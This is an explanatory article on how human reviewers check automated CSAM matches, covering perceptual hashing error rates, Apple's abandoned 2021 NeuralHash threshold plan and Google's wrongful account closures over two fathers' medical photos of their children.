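# Human review of automated content matches: how well it catches errors and what it costs in privacy

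## How an automated match reaches a human reviewer

Services such as cloud drives, email, chat apps and social networks commonly use automated checks to compare uploaded images with material already judged illegal or banned, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM). When an image matches, the company that runs the service (the provider) may delete the file, close the account and send a report that can reach the police. Because the automated check makes mistakes, many providers have a person review matches before taking these steps. The reviewer can only find the mistakes by opening the files, and some of them will be private, lawful photographs.

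*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of scanning by fourteen security researchers, describes the usual sequence. The provider picks a method for turning images into short codes and gives that method to an organisation that may lawfully hold illegal originals. This is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The organisation computes the codes of its originals and returns them as a list, called the hash database. The provider's servers then compute the code of every upload and compare it with the list. A matching file can go into a queue for a reviewer, who opens it and decides whether to confirm the match. If the reviewer confirms it, an American provider reports the file to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and NCMEC can pass the report to the police.

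### Hashes, distances and thresholds

Suppose a user saves a beach photograph to a cloud drive. The server computes a hash of it, a short code derived from the file. An exact (cryptographic) hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. The beach photograph will therefore not be flagged just because it resembles a banned picture. But a banned picture resaved at slightly lower quality will no longer match either.

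Perceptual hashes deal with that problem by giving similar-looking pictures the same or similar codes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes a simplified version. The method turns the picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square depending on how its brightness compares with the average. The example picture becomes 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. A smaller or slightly darker copy gives nearly the same 25 digits, but a quite different picture can too. Twenty-five digits allow about 34 million codes, so a billion photographs would average about thirty to a code.

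Working systems use longer codes. PDQ, which Meta released in 2019 for anyone to use, produces hashes of 256 binary digits, or bits. A server compares two PDQ hashes by counting the positions where they differ, called the Hamming distance. The hashes of unrelated images should differ in about half the positions, or 128. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), an early test of the method, reports that PDQ's developers regarded a distance of 30 or less as good grounds for a confident match. That cut-off is the threshold, and a match is a pair of hashes whose distance falls within it.

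How well 30 works depends on what has happened to the picture. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, altered 250,000 photographs from the website Flickr and measured how far each copy had moved from its original. In PDQ's 256 bits their averages come to roughly this:

| Change to the image | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|
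| Heavy compression | 2 bits |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 bits |
| Small thumbnail | 18 bits |
| Watermark in one corner | 26 bits |
| 5% cropped from each side | 83 bits |
| Black border | 101 bits |
| Mirror image | 127 bits |

With a threshold of 30, the server finds compressed and resized copies and most watermarked ones, but misses almost anything that a user has cropped, framed or flipped. A provider could raise the threshold to 90 to catch most of the cropped copies too. But distances between unrelated pairs in the same study averaged about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. If they follow a bell curve, about two unrelated pairs in a million fall below 90. The server compares each upload with the whole database, so with a million entries, most innocent uploads would match something.

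At 30 bits, pure chance almost never produces a false match, and the remaining false matches come from images that resemble each other. Among 50 million random pairs of unaltered photographs, the closest pair under PDQ differed by only about 10 bits, though McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates, so the two may have been near-copies of one scene. Unrelated pictures also become harder to tell apart when they share content. Adding the same black border to every photograph reduced the average distance between unrelated images under another method, Blockhash, from 49% of the bits to 33%.

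Faces seem to have a similar effect, which matters for a tool that searches for pictures of people. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, is the perceptual hash that NCMEC and many providers use. The European Commission told the European Parliament in 2023 that PhotoDNA's rate of false positives (files that a system flags although they are not what it is looking for) is no more than one in 50 billion. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) traces this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, one of PhotoDNA's creators, in which he does not explain how he arrived at it. The same number is among the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, so it may originally have been a target.

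Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used PhotoDNA to compare 202,599 celebrity portraits with one another. At a strict threshold, it matched one pair of plainly different pictures and missed 24% of the known duplicates. At a looser threshold, it matched 32 false pairs and missed 18%. A collection of pictures without people produced no false matches. These figures are not error rates for a working service, because posed portraits are unusually alike and only a few organisations can run the test on real CSAM.

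The portraits help interpret the Commission's figure of one error in 50 billion. They make about 20 billion pairs, and one false pair in 20 billion is not much worse than the Commission's rate, provided its figure counts comparisons rather than images. But one error in 50 billion comparisons would still mean that a database of a million entries wrongly flags one innocent upload in 50,000.

### Finding what nobody has listed

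Neither an exact nor a perceptual hash can find a new photograph, because the list has no entry for it to match. A perceptual hash will match an altered copy that is new to the server, but only because the original is on the list.

Providers use classifiers to find new material. A classifier is a model trained on large sets of banned and harmless images to estimate whether an unfamiliar file belongs with the banned ones. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy summary, recommends classifiers because they can detect abuse images that are newly made or have hardly circulated. *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, from the Tech Coalition, an industry body for child protection, reports a 2023 survey in which 89% of member companies used at least one image hash-matcher and 57% used a classifier for unlisted CSAM.

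When a hash match reaches a reviewer, someone should already have looked at the original and judged it illegal, but nobody has yet judged a file flagged by a classifier. Google's procedures reflect this difference. *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022), a statement by the company's head of trust and safety operations, states that about 90% of the imagery Google reports matches known CSAM. For the rest, specialists look at each new image before Google reports it.

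### Three ways for a flag to be wrong

In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026) defends hash matching on behalf of the Internet Watch Foundation by reducing it to whether a number is in the database. If it is, Sexton concludes, the image shows a child being abused. That is right for an exact hash of a correctly listed file, but in other cases the conclusion can be wrong in three ways. The article also calls for human oversight and for redress when a flag is false.

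The upload may be an innocent picture whose hash happens to be close to a listed one. Perceptual hashes measure how similar pictures look, regardless of what they show. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. A classifier can make a similar mistake without any listed image. Reviewers are most useful for these errors because they can open the picture and see that it shows, for example, a beach.

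A bad entry is a harmless file that was added to the database by mistake or malice. A reviewer who sees the matching upload can often clear the user if the picture is plainly lawful and the reviewer resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's finding. Repairing the database is harder. Providers generally cannot keep the originals of CSAM, so the reviewer has nothing to compare the upload with and cannot tell a bad entry from a lookalike.

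Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which concern intimate images shared without consent, take account of this. Under the draft, a provider that has seen only a perceptual match may conclude that the entry is wrong if it reasonably believes the two hashes are exactly the same. A match that is only close does not show whether the entry is wrong. The distinction matters because a wrong entry affects everyone who has a copy of the same harmless picture until someone removes the entry, whereas a lookalike harms one user.

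Sometimes the system recognises a file correctly, but the user is innocent because of facts outside the picture. A parent may have photographed a child's rash for a doctor. A couple may have agreed to share an intimate picture that one of them later added to the matching list in anger, or a user may have received an illegal file unasked and be about to report it. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary on British proposals, notes that for many offences, guilt depends on information from outside the platform. A reviewer who sees only the image cannot catch these errors, however careful or well trained. Catching them requires the surrounding messages, the account's history or an explanation from the user, most of which expose more of somebody's private life.

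### Where a reviewer can stand

Industry groups present hash matching as a way to protect privacy. The Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection*, a summary of a 2026 webinar with Microsoft, Google and Snap, stresses that companies can identify known CSAM without viewing the image. The comparison doesn't require anyone to view the image, but a reviewer may view it after a match, depending on where the provider places human review in its process.

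In review before action, a person opens the flagged file before the provider restricts or reports anyone. A reviewer therefore sees every false positive, and if the reviewer clears the file, its owner may never learn that someone opened it. According to Google's *Tools for partners*, partners using CSAI Match, YouTube's tool for finding known abuse videos, are supposed to review and confirm each match before reporting it. A provider can also postpone the review. Under a plan Apple proposed in 2021, nobody would have opened anything until about thirty of an account's photos had matched.

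Review on appeal happens after the penalty and only for users who complain, so the reviewer opens far fewer innocent files. The reviewer may also learn more about each file, because the user can provide information missing from the picture. Jasper promised that people appealing to Google would be able to submit documents from independent professionals. But by the time a user appeals, the account is closed and the police may already have a report.

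A provider can also let the system act alone and have people check some of its matches afterwards. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) distinguishes this quality assurance, which measures how the technology performs, from review that decides cases or settles complaints. Ofcom expects providers to check more when they are less confident in the results, and to look at some content that the system did not flag, because they cannot otherwise count what it missed. The guidance covers material that users post publicly. In private storage, the same search for misses would mean opening files that nobody had any reason to suspect.

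Finally, a company can report a match without anyone there reviewing it. In 2008 Google automated the removal and reporting of images that it had already identified, "without humans having to review them again", according to Google's *Continuing the fight against child sexual abuse online*. Every later copy then depends on the judgement one person made when the image was listed. Jasper describes Google's reviewers in 2022 as confirming hash matches too, but promises review of every item only for new imagery. When no employee has opened the file, the first person to open it may work for NCMEC or the police, which has legal consequences in the United States.

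Some arrangements combine human review with automatic action. Under Ofcom's draft code on intimate images, a provider would review the first match with any entry that nobody had verified when it was listed. The provider could then act on later matches automatically if it trusts the technology enough.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, users upload one billion images, of which 10,000 are copies of listed material. The system flags all 10,000, plus one in every million innocent images, which adds about 1,000 false positives. Precision is the share of flagged images that are copies of listed material, here 10,000 out of 11,000, or 91%.

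Each of the 11,000 files goes to a reviewer before the provider acts. The reviewer clears 95% of the innocent files and wrongly dismisses 2% of the true matches. The right-hand column shows a less exact system, which flags one innocent image in 100,000.

| | One in 1,000,000 | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True matches flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent files flagged | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Precision before review | 91% | 50% |
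| Innocent files the reviewer clears | 950 | 9,500 |
| Innocent files the reviewer confirms | 50 | 500 |
| True matches the reviewer dismisses | 200 | 200 |
| Precision after review | 99.5% | 95% |
| Innocent files a person has opened | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose a service holds a billion images, of which 10,000 are true matches. A system that catches all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent image in 100,000 will produce about 10,000 false flags, so half its flags will be wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the base rate (how common true matches are) as well as the system's error rate. If the service held only 1,000 true matches, a system that wrongly flagged just one innocent image in a million would still have a precision of about 50%. A provider therefore cannot apply a precision figure from a public forum where people swap banned files to a service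 that mostly holds family photographs.

The reviewer does a great deal of good in both columns, but each false positive caught is an innocent private file that someone has seen, so the loss of privacy grows with the benefit. In the left-hand column, a reviewer opened 1,000 such files to spare 950 owners a ban or a police report, and also missed 200 true matches.

The 95% figure also assumes that a reviewer can tell from the image alone that a file is innocent. If 200 of the 1,000 innocent files could be recognized as innocent only from their context, a reviewer who saw only the image would wrongly confirm all 200, along with 40 of the other 800. The number of wrongly confirmed files would rise from 50 to 240, while the number of innocent files opened would stay the same.

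The stage at which a reviewer checks matches affects how many innocent users have their files seen and how many lose their accounts. Suppose each of the thousand innocent files in the left-hand column belongs to a different user. If review happens only on appeal and one in five of the wrongly banned users appeals, the reviewer opens 200 innocent files and clears 190 of them, so 810 innocent people stay banned. If the reviewer instead checks a random 1% of matches, about ten innocent files are seen and the provider can estimate its precision at about 91%, but the check does nothing for the roughly 990 users whose files weren't sampled. With no reviewer, no employee sees any of the innocent files, and all thousand owners lose their accounts.

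## Apple's 2021 plan to review photos after thirty matches

In August 2021 Apple announced a system in which a person would check every flagged account before Apple reported it. Under the plan, reviewers would almost never have seen an innocent photo, because they could not have opened a flagged photo until about thirty photos in the same account had matched a list of known CSAM.

The plan would have covered photos being uploaded from an Apple device to iCloud Photos, the company's online photo library, at first only for users in the United States. Apple never launched it, but published the design in unusual detail, so outsiders could work out what the reviewer was meant to do and how likely a reviewer was to succeed.

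### From the phone to the reviewer

Apple (2021) described the list of banned images in a security review of the plan. Child-protection organisations would supply the hashes, as they do for other providers, but Apple would keep only those submitted separately by at least two organisations under different governments. It would then encrypt the list so that nobody could read it, and ship the same copy to every user inside the operating system.

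Under Apple's plan, a user's phone would run each picture through a neural network before uploading it, to compute a 96-bit perceptual hash called a NeuralHash. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a colour photograph and a black-and-white copy, which have the same NeuralHash. Although NeuralHash uses a neural network, it is not a classifier. Apple did not train it on CSAM, and it does not estimate what a picture shows.

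The phone then compares the hash with the list using private set intersection, which finds the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest. This does not reveal to the phone whether the photo of the dog matched. If it did, someone with a collection of illegal images could test them one by one and learn which were safe to upload.

The phone puts the encrypted result in a "safety voucher" and uploads it with the photo. The voucher also holds the NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy of the picture. Two layers of encryption protect these contents, according to Pinkas (2021) in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, an assessment that Apple published. Apple's servers can remove the outer layer only if the photo matches the list. Removing it gives them one share of the key to the inner layer, which still encrypts the contents. The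 phone uses the same inner key for all of the account's photos, so each match brings Apple one share closer to reconstructing it.

Splitting a key in this way is called threshold secret sharing. With a threshold of two, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share could be another point on that line. Any two shares determine the line and so reveal the key, but one share is not enough because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A threshold of 30 uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine, so someone with 29 shares knows nothing about the key, however much computing power they have.

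Apple could still have counted the outer layers it removed and learned that an account had, say, four matches. To prevent this, the phone would replace some real vouchers with dummies that looked like matches. Below the threshold, Apple would see only the combined total of real matches and dummies.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could open the vouchers of the matching photos and no others. Its servers would first run a different perceptual hash on the visual derivatives to reject images altered to cause false NeuralHash matches. If that hash also matched, a reviewer would look at the derivatives. If the reviewer saw CSAM, they would close the account and report the user to NCMEC, and the user could appeal. Otherwise, they would leave the account alone and pass the case to Apple's engineers.

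### Where "one in a trillion" comes from

Apple tested NeuralHash by comparing 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with hashes from NCMEC's collection, and got three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 adult pornographic images produced none.

Sarah Jamie Lewis pointed out in Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* that WhatsApp users were already sending 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017. Even at Apple's measured rate of three false matches per 100 million photos, that volume would give reviewers 135 innocent photos to open every day.

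Apple added the threshold to avoid this. For safety it assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million, which is about 33 times the rate it had measured. (Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude, which is generous.) Take a user with 100,000 innocent photos. The expected number of false matches is

100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1

so about nine in ten such users would have no false match at all. If each error is independent of the others, the number of false matches follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare events. The chance of 30 or more is then almost the same as the chance of exactly 30:

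e^-0.1 × 0.1^30 / 30! ≈ 3 × 10^-63

Apple promised far less than this. It undertook to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion, or 10^-12. The two numbers differ so much because Apple chose its threshold for an imaginary library, larger than any that a customer actually had. In Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla noted that one could work backwards from Apple's figures to the size of that library, but left the sum undone. The same formula gives the answer:

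| Photos in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 3 × 10^-63 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 × 10^-33 |
| 5.8 million | 5.8 | 1 × 10^-12 |
| 10 million | 10 | 3 × 10^-7 |

At the error rate Apple assumed for NeuralHash, a threshold of thirty matches would have kept the chance of a wrongful flag below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos. For a library of 100,000, a threshold of eight would have been enough. With the threshold at thirty, NeuralHash could have wrongly matched one in every 17,000 photos in that smaller library, nearly 60 times Apple's assumed rate, before the chance of a wrongful flag reached one in a trillion.

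Lewis objected that Apple's test was too small, and that nobody outside the company knew which photos were in it or how long the list was. The objection about size is weaker than the other two. The test produced three errors in 100 million photos, so the true rate for photos of the same kind is unlikely to be above nine in 100 million, well under one in a million. But a longer list gives every innocent photo more chances to match something, and NeuralHash may make far more mistakes with some subjects than with others. If so, an average over 100 million unknown photos is a poor guide to the error rate in any one person's library.

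### Photos that fail together

The calculation multiplies thirty small probabilities, which is valid only if the errors are independent, and in a real photo library they are not. A parent might hold down the shutter and take thirty frames of a child on a swing. Apple said NeuralHash's main purpose was to give such similar pictures the same hash. So if one frame happens to share a hash with a listed image, the other 29 may too.

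In the worst case, all thirty frames in a burst have the same hash, so a single coincidence takes the account to the threshold. Apple's assumption puts the chance of that at one in a million. If a billion accounts each contained one such burst, about 1,000 would reach the threshold by accident, or about 30 at the lower error rate that Apple measured. Both figures far exceed the 0.001 accounts implied by Apple's promised limit.

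The real figure would be lower, partly because NeuralHash often misses the duplicates it was designed to catch. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran it on the celebrity portraits they also used to test PhotoDNA, and it failed to give matching hashes to 65% of the known duplicates and near-duplicates. Many frames in a burst would therefore get different hashes, so it would take a longer burst to produce thirty matches.

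The second hash would also help. If it too failed once in a million times, independently of NeuralHash, both would have to fail on the same scene, and the chance for one burst would fall back to one in a trillion. But Apple published no error rate for the second hash and did not mention bursts when it explained the threshold. One in a trillion may have been about right for the whole system, but Apple's published calculation does not establish that.

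### What the 2026 evaluation found

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, also found 12 cases in which plainly different portraits had exactly the same NeuralHash. The first appeared after about 70,000 pictures. If the hash's 96 bits were evenly spread and independent, the first would be expected only after about 280 trillion. Pictures without people again produced no collisions. Collisions were much more common after heavy blurring, with 588 of the blurred portraits sharing a hash with a different picture.

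By one estimate, about 5.5% of the portraits in a set of 100 million would share a NeuralHash with another portrait in the set. That percentage grows with the size of the set, because any two portraits in it can collide. Apple would have compared each photo with a fixed list instead, so the estimate doesn't measure the share of photos that Apple would have flagged wrongly.

The 12 collisions among the portraits' roughly 20 billion pairs amount to about one for every 1.7 billion comparisons. Apple never disclosed the length of its list. If the list had a million entries, about one portrait in 1,700 would match an entry by chance, and a user with 100,000 portraits would have nearly 60 false matches, nearly twice the threshold of 30.

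That is much too pessimistic for a real library, because it assumes that the user's photos and the banned images are all posed close-ups of faces. Apple's test against hashes of real CSAM gave an error rate about 20,000 times lower. The gap between the two results supports Lewis's point about subject matter. A library of 100,000 photos would reach Apple's limit at an error rate of one in 17,000, and the rate for the portraits was ten times higher. The guarantee stops holding somewhere between a typical customer's library and an archive of celebrity head shots, but nobody has published data that show where.

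Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that the threshold and the human check could have reduced false alarms substantially. They also note that most of the celebrities are white and that no organisation with access to CSAM had agreed to repeat the test. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results and was looking into solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed, and a newer version that appeared on Macs in 2024 performed about as badly.

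The threshold also meant that Apple could not have seen, or even counted, the matches of a user who stored 29 listed images. If NeuralHash missed altered copies of CSAM as often as it missed near-duplicate portraits, a user would have needed about 85 altered copies to produce thirty matches. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, another assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) considered the system nearly certain to find anyone who tried to store many known images. That conclusion is consistent with these figures, but it does not cover people with small collections.

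### Collisions made on purpose

A low probability of accidental false matches does not protect against someone who creates them deliberately. In August 2021 a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and published it. Within 48 hours, according to Abelson and colleagues, anonymous users had produced several pairs of different pictures with identical hashes. Someone could send such pictures to an enemy, or spread them widely to overwhelm Apple's reviewers with false alarms.

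MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported Apple's reply that the extracted code was a generic version and would differ from the final one. Apple also pointed to the human review and to the second hash, which would run privately on its servers.

The second hash is a reasonable defence as long as it stays secret. Rescorla, on Educated Guesswork, thought secrecy was feasible because Apple would never put the hash on users' phones and could replace it if it leaked. Abelson and colleagues were less hopeful about using several hashes together, since changes to an image that cause errors in one perceptual hash tend to cause errors in others.

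If both hashes failed, only the human reviewer could catch the error. The reviewer would see that an altered photo of a cat was still a photo of a cat, so the person who received it would keep their account. Large numbers of such pictures would be a harder problem, because reviewers would have to spend time on each batch of thirty while reports of real abuse waited in the same queue.

### What Apple asked of its reviewers

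Apple relied on its reviewers to catch any errors left after the earlier steps and, more ambitiously, to make tampering with the list pointless.

Apple could not inspect the images behind the hashes, and it openly assumed that a child-protection organisation might add some that were not CSAM, either by mistake or because a government forced it to. The rule about two organisations was meant to keep such entries out. If one got in anyway, the reviewer was supposed to stop it from doing harm.

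Apple's reviewers, like those elsewhere, would have no originals to compare with the matches. On this argument, that weakness becomes an advantage, because they would judge only whether the picture in front of them was CSAM. If a government added photographs of a banned demonstration to the list, the reviewer would see a demonstration and file no report. To get anyone reported, the government would also have to tell the reviewers which lawful pictures to look out for and force them to cooperate. Apple promised to refuse any such request.

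Apple also tried to guard against its own reviewers. They would have no control over the matching system, so a corrupt or frightened reviewer could report only accounts that had already passed the threshold.

The case for human review is fairly good for ordinary errors, but Forsyth's claim that it would "ensure" that harmless users never faced police action is too strong. If Apple's figures were right, a reviewer might work for years without seeing a false alarm, and every case would arrive with thirty matches and confirmation from a second hash. These conditions would strongly encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily.

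### Judging from a small copy

The reviewer would also have had only a "visual derivative" of each photo to examine. Apple gave a low-resolution version as an example, but did not publish its size or sharpness. Educated Guesswork noted that this was vague, and inferred that a person would at least have to be able to recognise the picture. The voucher contained no key to the full photo, and Apple could not ask the phone for a better copy.

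Showing reviewers only a small copy of each photo spares the user some embarrassment. A small copy is probably enough to tell a beach, a cat or a demonstration from the abuse of a young child. It is much less help in telling a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old, and it may hide the detail that shows an image is lawful. Reviewers would have had at least thirty pictures, which would have made up for some of the lost detail, since a doubtful picture is easier to interpret next to clear ones.

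But Apple did not explain what to do with a mixed set, such as five pictures that were CSAM and 25 that were not. It instructed reviewers to confirm that "the visual derivatives are CSAM". *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, a study by Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk for the same 2026 conference, turns Apple's plan into a formal model in which a single picture that is not CSAM counts as evidence of a design flaw. The model does not specify what should then happen to the user with five illegal images.

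### Could a reviewer resist a government?

Canetti and his co-authors divide the plan into parts that cryptography guarantees, parts that depend on software working as intended, and parts that depend on human decisions. They put the reviewer in the last group because no algorithm can define a correct review. Cryptography can guarantee that Apple is unable to open a voucher below the threshold, but there is no comparable guarantee that a reviewer will refuse an improper request.

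A lot depends on who the reviewers are. Apple called them only "Apple human reviewers" and did not say whether they would be employees or contractors, or which country they would work in. It had used contractors to listen to Siri recordings a few years earlier. The question was less urgent because the launch was to be limited to the United States, but Apple said that the programme would expand over time.

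Abelson and colleagues argue that a provider will eventually comply with the demands of countries where it has large sales or employs staff. They also object to relying on trusted insiders, citing the trader who ruined Barings Bank despite having management's trust. They advise keeping people out of security-critical steps as far as possible, whereas Apple made a human reviewer its last safeguard.

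Rescorla doubted that the other safeguards would make the system depend much less on the reviewer. Two governments could get around the rule about separate jurisdictions by agreeing to add each other's images. Apple could also run searches aimed at one country, even with an identical list on every phone, by including every country's entries in the list and sorting the matches on its servers. The software treats the entries as "just images", as an earlier post on Educated Guesswork put it, and would look for copies of a famous digital artwork as readily as for CSAM.

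Apple's argument holds up well against secret tampering, though open legal demands need a separate answer. Every reviewer who had to report a lawful picture would know about the scheme, which would make it hard to keep secret. Reviewers would also notice a mistaken entry the first time it pushed an account over the threshold.

An open legal demand is different, because if a country required Apple to report certain political images, reviewers who reported them would be following the law and their employer's instructions. The only obstacle would be Apple's promise to refuse, which is a policy Apple can change. Lewis saw a sign of this in the two-jurisdiction rule, which Apple added about a week after the first announcement, following complaints from critics. She quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who concluded that the plan's only real limit was how much criticism Apple could stand.

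Reviewers see the matched photos even if they decide not to report them. If someone had added pictures of a demonstration to the list, a reviewer at Apple would have seen the matching photos of every user who had at least thirty. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) likewise concluded in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* that a tampered database could expose innocent photos to whoever reviews the matches. Apple's procedure for a false alarm ends with its engineers and includes no step for telling the user that someone has looked at their photos.

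Canetti and colleagues also found a gap in the protection of people below the threshold that had gone unnoticed in years of public debate. The gap arises because Apple saved space by storing photos with convergent encryption, which derives a file's key from the file itself. When two users store the same file, the encrypted versions are identical, so Apple needs to keep only one.

Once one user passed the threshold and Apple saw what a photo showed, it could look up everyone else who stored the identical file, including people with a single match. The researchers think the law might even have required Apple to report those people, though they stress that this is not a lawyer's reading. Their model assumes that reviewers see full photos, while Apple planned to show them only small copies, but Apple could identify people below the threshold either way. This would also affect innocent people,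 because a harmless picture that matched by mistake could be one that thousands of people had saved.

### Withdrawal and lawsuits

Apple postponed the launch in autumn 2021, after the attacks on NeuralHash and protests from privacy groups, and dropped the plan in December 2022. Abelson and colleagues were otherwise severe critics, but they credited Apple for publishing the design before using it and for delaying when researchers found problems.

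Apple has since defended the decision in court. According to The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit on Section 230*, the company argued in its filings that it had chosen other measures over approaches it considered a risk to every user's security. One of these measures is Communication Safety, which warns children about sensitive images in the Messages app. It works on the device and sends nothing to a reviewer, but it does not look for known CSAM in stored photos.

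According to Cult of Mac, the plaintiffs in that case argued that Apple had left abuse survivors exposed by abandoning NeuralHash without replacing it. A federal judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 under Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for much of what their users store and post. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers did not dispute the judge's reading of the law and called on Congress to act, though the plaintiffs were also considering an appeal. The ruling concerned Apple's liability, so it did not settle whether the plan would have worked.

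West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, sued Apple separately in February 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Apple iCloud accused of failing to stop 'child porn' in West Virginia* (2026) reported that the complaint objects to Apple's decision to abandon the detection technology and to its wider use of end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading stored files. In July, BNN Bloomberg (2026) described the case as ongoing, and a court has ruled that it belongs in state court.

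The West Virginia Attorney General's Office announced that ruling in *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*, which compared the number of reports that companies made in 2023. Apple made 267, Google 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. The ratio gives an idea of how rarely Apple finds CSAM, but it does not measure how much each company hosts, because the companies run very different services and the counts include duplicates and mistakes. Had the plan gone ahead, Apple's reviewers would have opened photos from accounts that nobody at the company examines today. By Apple's own figures, almost all of those accounts would have belonged to people storing CSAM.

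## Google's reviewers and the medical photos of two children

Apple planned to search only for copies of listed images, so its system could hardly have caught a photograph that a parent had just taken. Google also searches for new images. In February 2021 its software flagged photos that two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, had taken of their young sons' genitals for a doctor. Google's reviewers confirmed the flags, and the company closed both accounts and reported the men. Police in both cities investigated and found no crime, but Google kept the accounts closed.

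Kashmir Hill reported the cases in The New York Times in August 2022, calling the fathers Mark and Cassio.

### What happened to the fathers

Mark's toddler had a painful swelling, and his wife booked an emergency video consultation for the next morning. A nurse asked for photos in advance, according to Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*, which summarises Hill's article. His wife texted the photos from Mark's Android phone to her iPhone and uploaded them to the health provider's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

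Mark's phone seems to have backed the photos up to Google automatically, though Techdirt's *Horrifying* says the text message set off the scan. Two days after he took the photos, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. He lost his email, his contacts and the record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile carrier, and without it he couldn't receive the security codes for his accounts elsewhere.

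Mark had once worked as a software engineer on similar detection tools. According to TechSpot, he assumed that a human moderator would look at the photos and resolve the problem, but a reviewer had already confirmed the flag. Google rejected his appeal.

Within a week of the photos, the San Francisco police served a warrant on Google for everything in Mark's account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation in December 2021, when a letter arrived with copies of the warrants. He asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, but the investigator said he could do nothing. Mark appealed to Google again, enclosing the police report, and Google refused again.

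In Houston, a paediatrician had asked Cassio for photos to diagnose an infection. His phone backed them up to Google Photos, and he sent them to his wife through Google's messaging service. Google disabled his email while the couple were buying a house. The Houston police cleared him too. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that Google had accused the two men within a day of each other. This could be a coincidence, or the software or the review may have been working badly that week.

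Neither father recovered his account, according to an update from Hill in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*. One retrieved some of the data that Google had turned over to the police.

### What the reviewer confirmed

TechSpot attributed the flag on Mark's photos partly to PhotoDNA. That is very unlikely, because Mark had only just taken the photos and nobody could yet have added them to a hash database. Stratechery's *Rights, Laws, and Google*, a commentary on Hill's article, describes how machine learning found the photos and a human reviewer confirmed the find before the police heard of it. So the flag came from a classifier, and a person reviewed it before Google acted.

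Nobody had judged the photos before, which made the reviewer's job harder, and Google closed the accounts without waiting for anyone outside the company to check. The stakes were also higher, because if a new photo shows abuse, a child may be in danger now, possibly from the person who took it. A new photo that doesn't show abuse is probably a family's own picture, and a reviewer who misjudges it accuses a parent of abusing their child.

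Hill has seen Mark's photos and wrote that "the decision to flag them was understandable", since they were explicit. But nudity alone does not make a picture illegal in the United States. Federal law requires sexually explicit conduct, which includes a "lascivious" display of the genitals. A reviewer can hardly tell a lascivious close-up from a clinical one without some idea of why someone took it, so missing the background can mean misjudging the picture itself.

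Google's reviewers looked for a medical reason. Claire Lilley, the company's head of child safety operations, said they had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's photos. TechSpot reported that paediatricians train the reviewers to notice such signs, but that Google does not consult medical experts on individual cases. Mark's son had a swelling, which a stranger may not recognise without knowing how the child normally looks.

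The lack of a rash was also weak evidence of abuse. Suppose half of all medical photos show a rash or redness that a trained layperson would notice, and abuse images never do. A reviewer who starts out thinking a photo is equally likely to be medical or abusive, and then sees no rash, should lower the chance that it is medical only from one in two to one in three. That might still justify a report to NCMEC, but it is a poor basis for permanently closing someone's account.

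### From one photo to the whole account

Lilley said that a further review of Mark's account, beyond the flagged photos, had found a video from six months earlier that showed a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could not remember the video and could no longer open it, but he guessed that he had filmed his wife and son one morning at home. According to EFF, Google's employees had looked through his entire collection of photos of family and friends.

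A search like this is supposed to provide the context that one image lacks, but in Mark's case it gave another reason to suspect him. Many parents of toddlers have a picture of a naked child or a half-dressed adult, so finding one is weak evidence that a parent is an abuser. A reviewer who has already confirmed the first image may still count a picture like this as corroboration.

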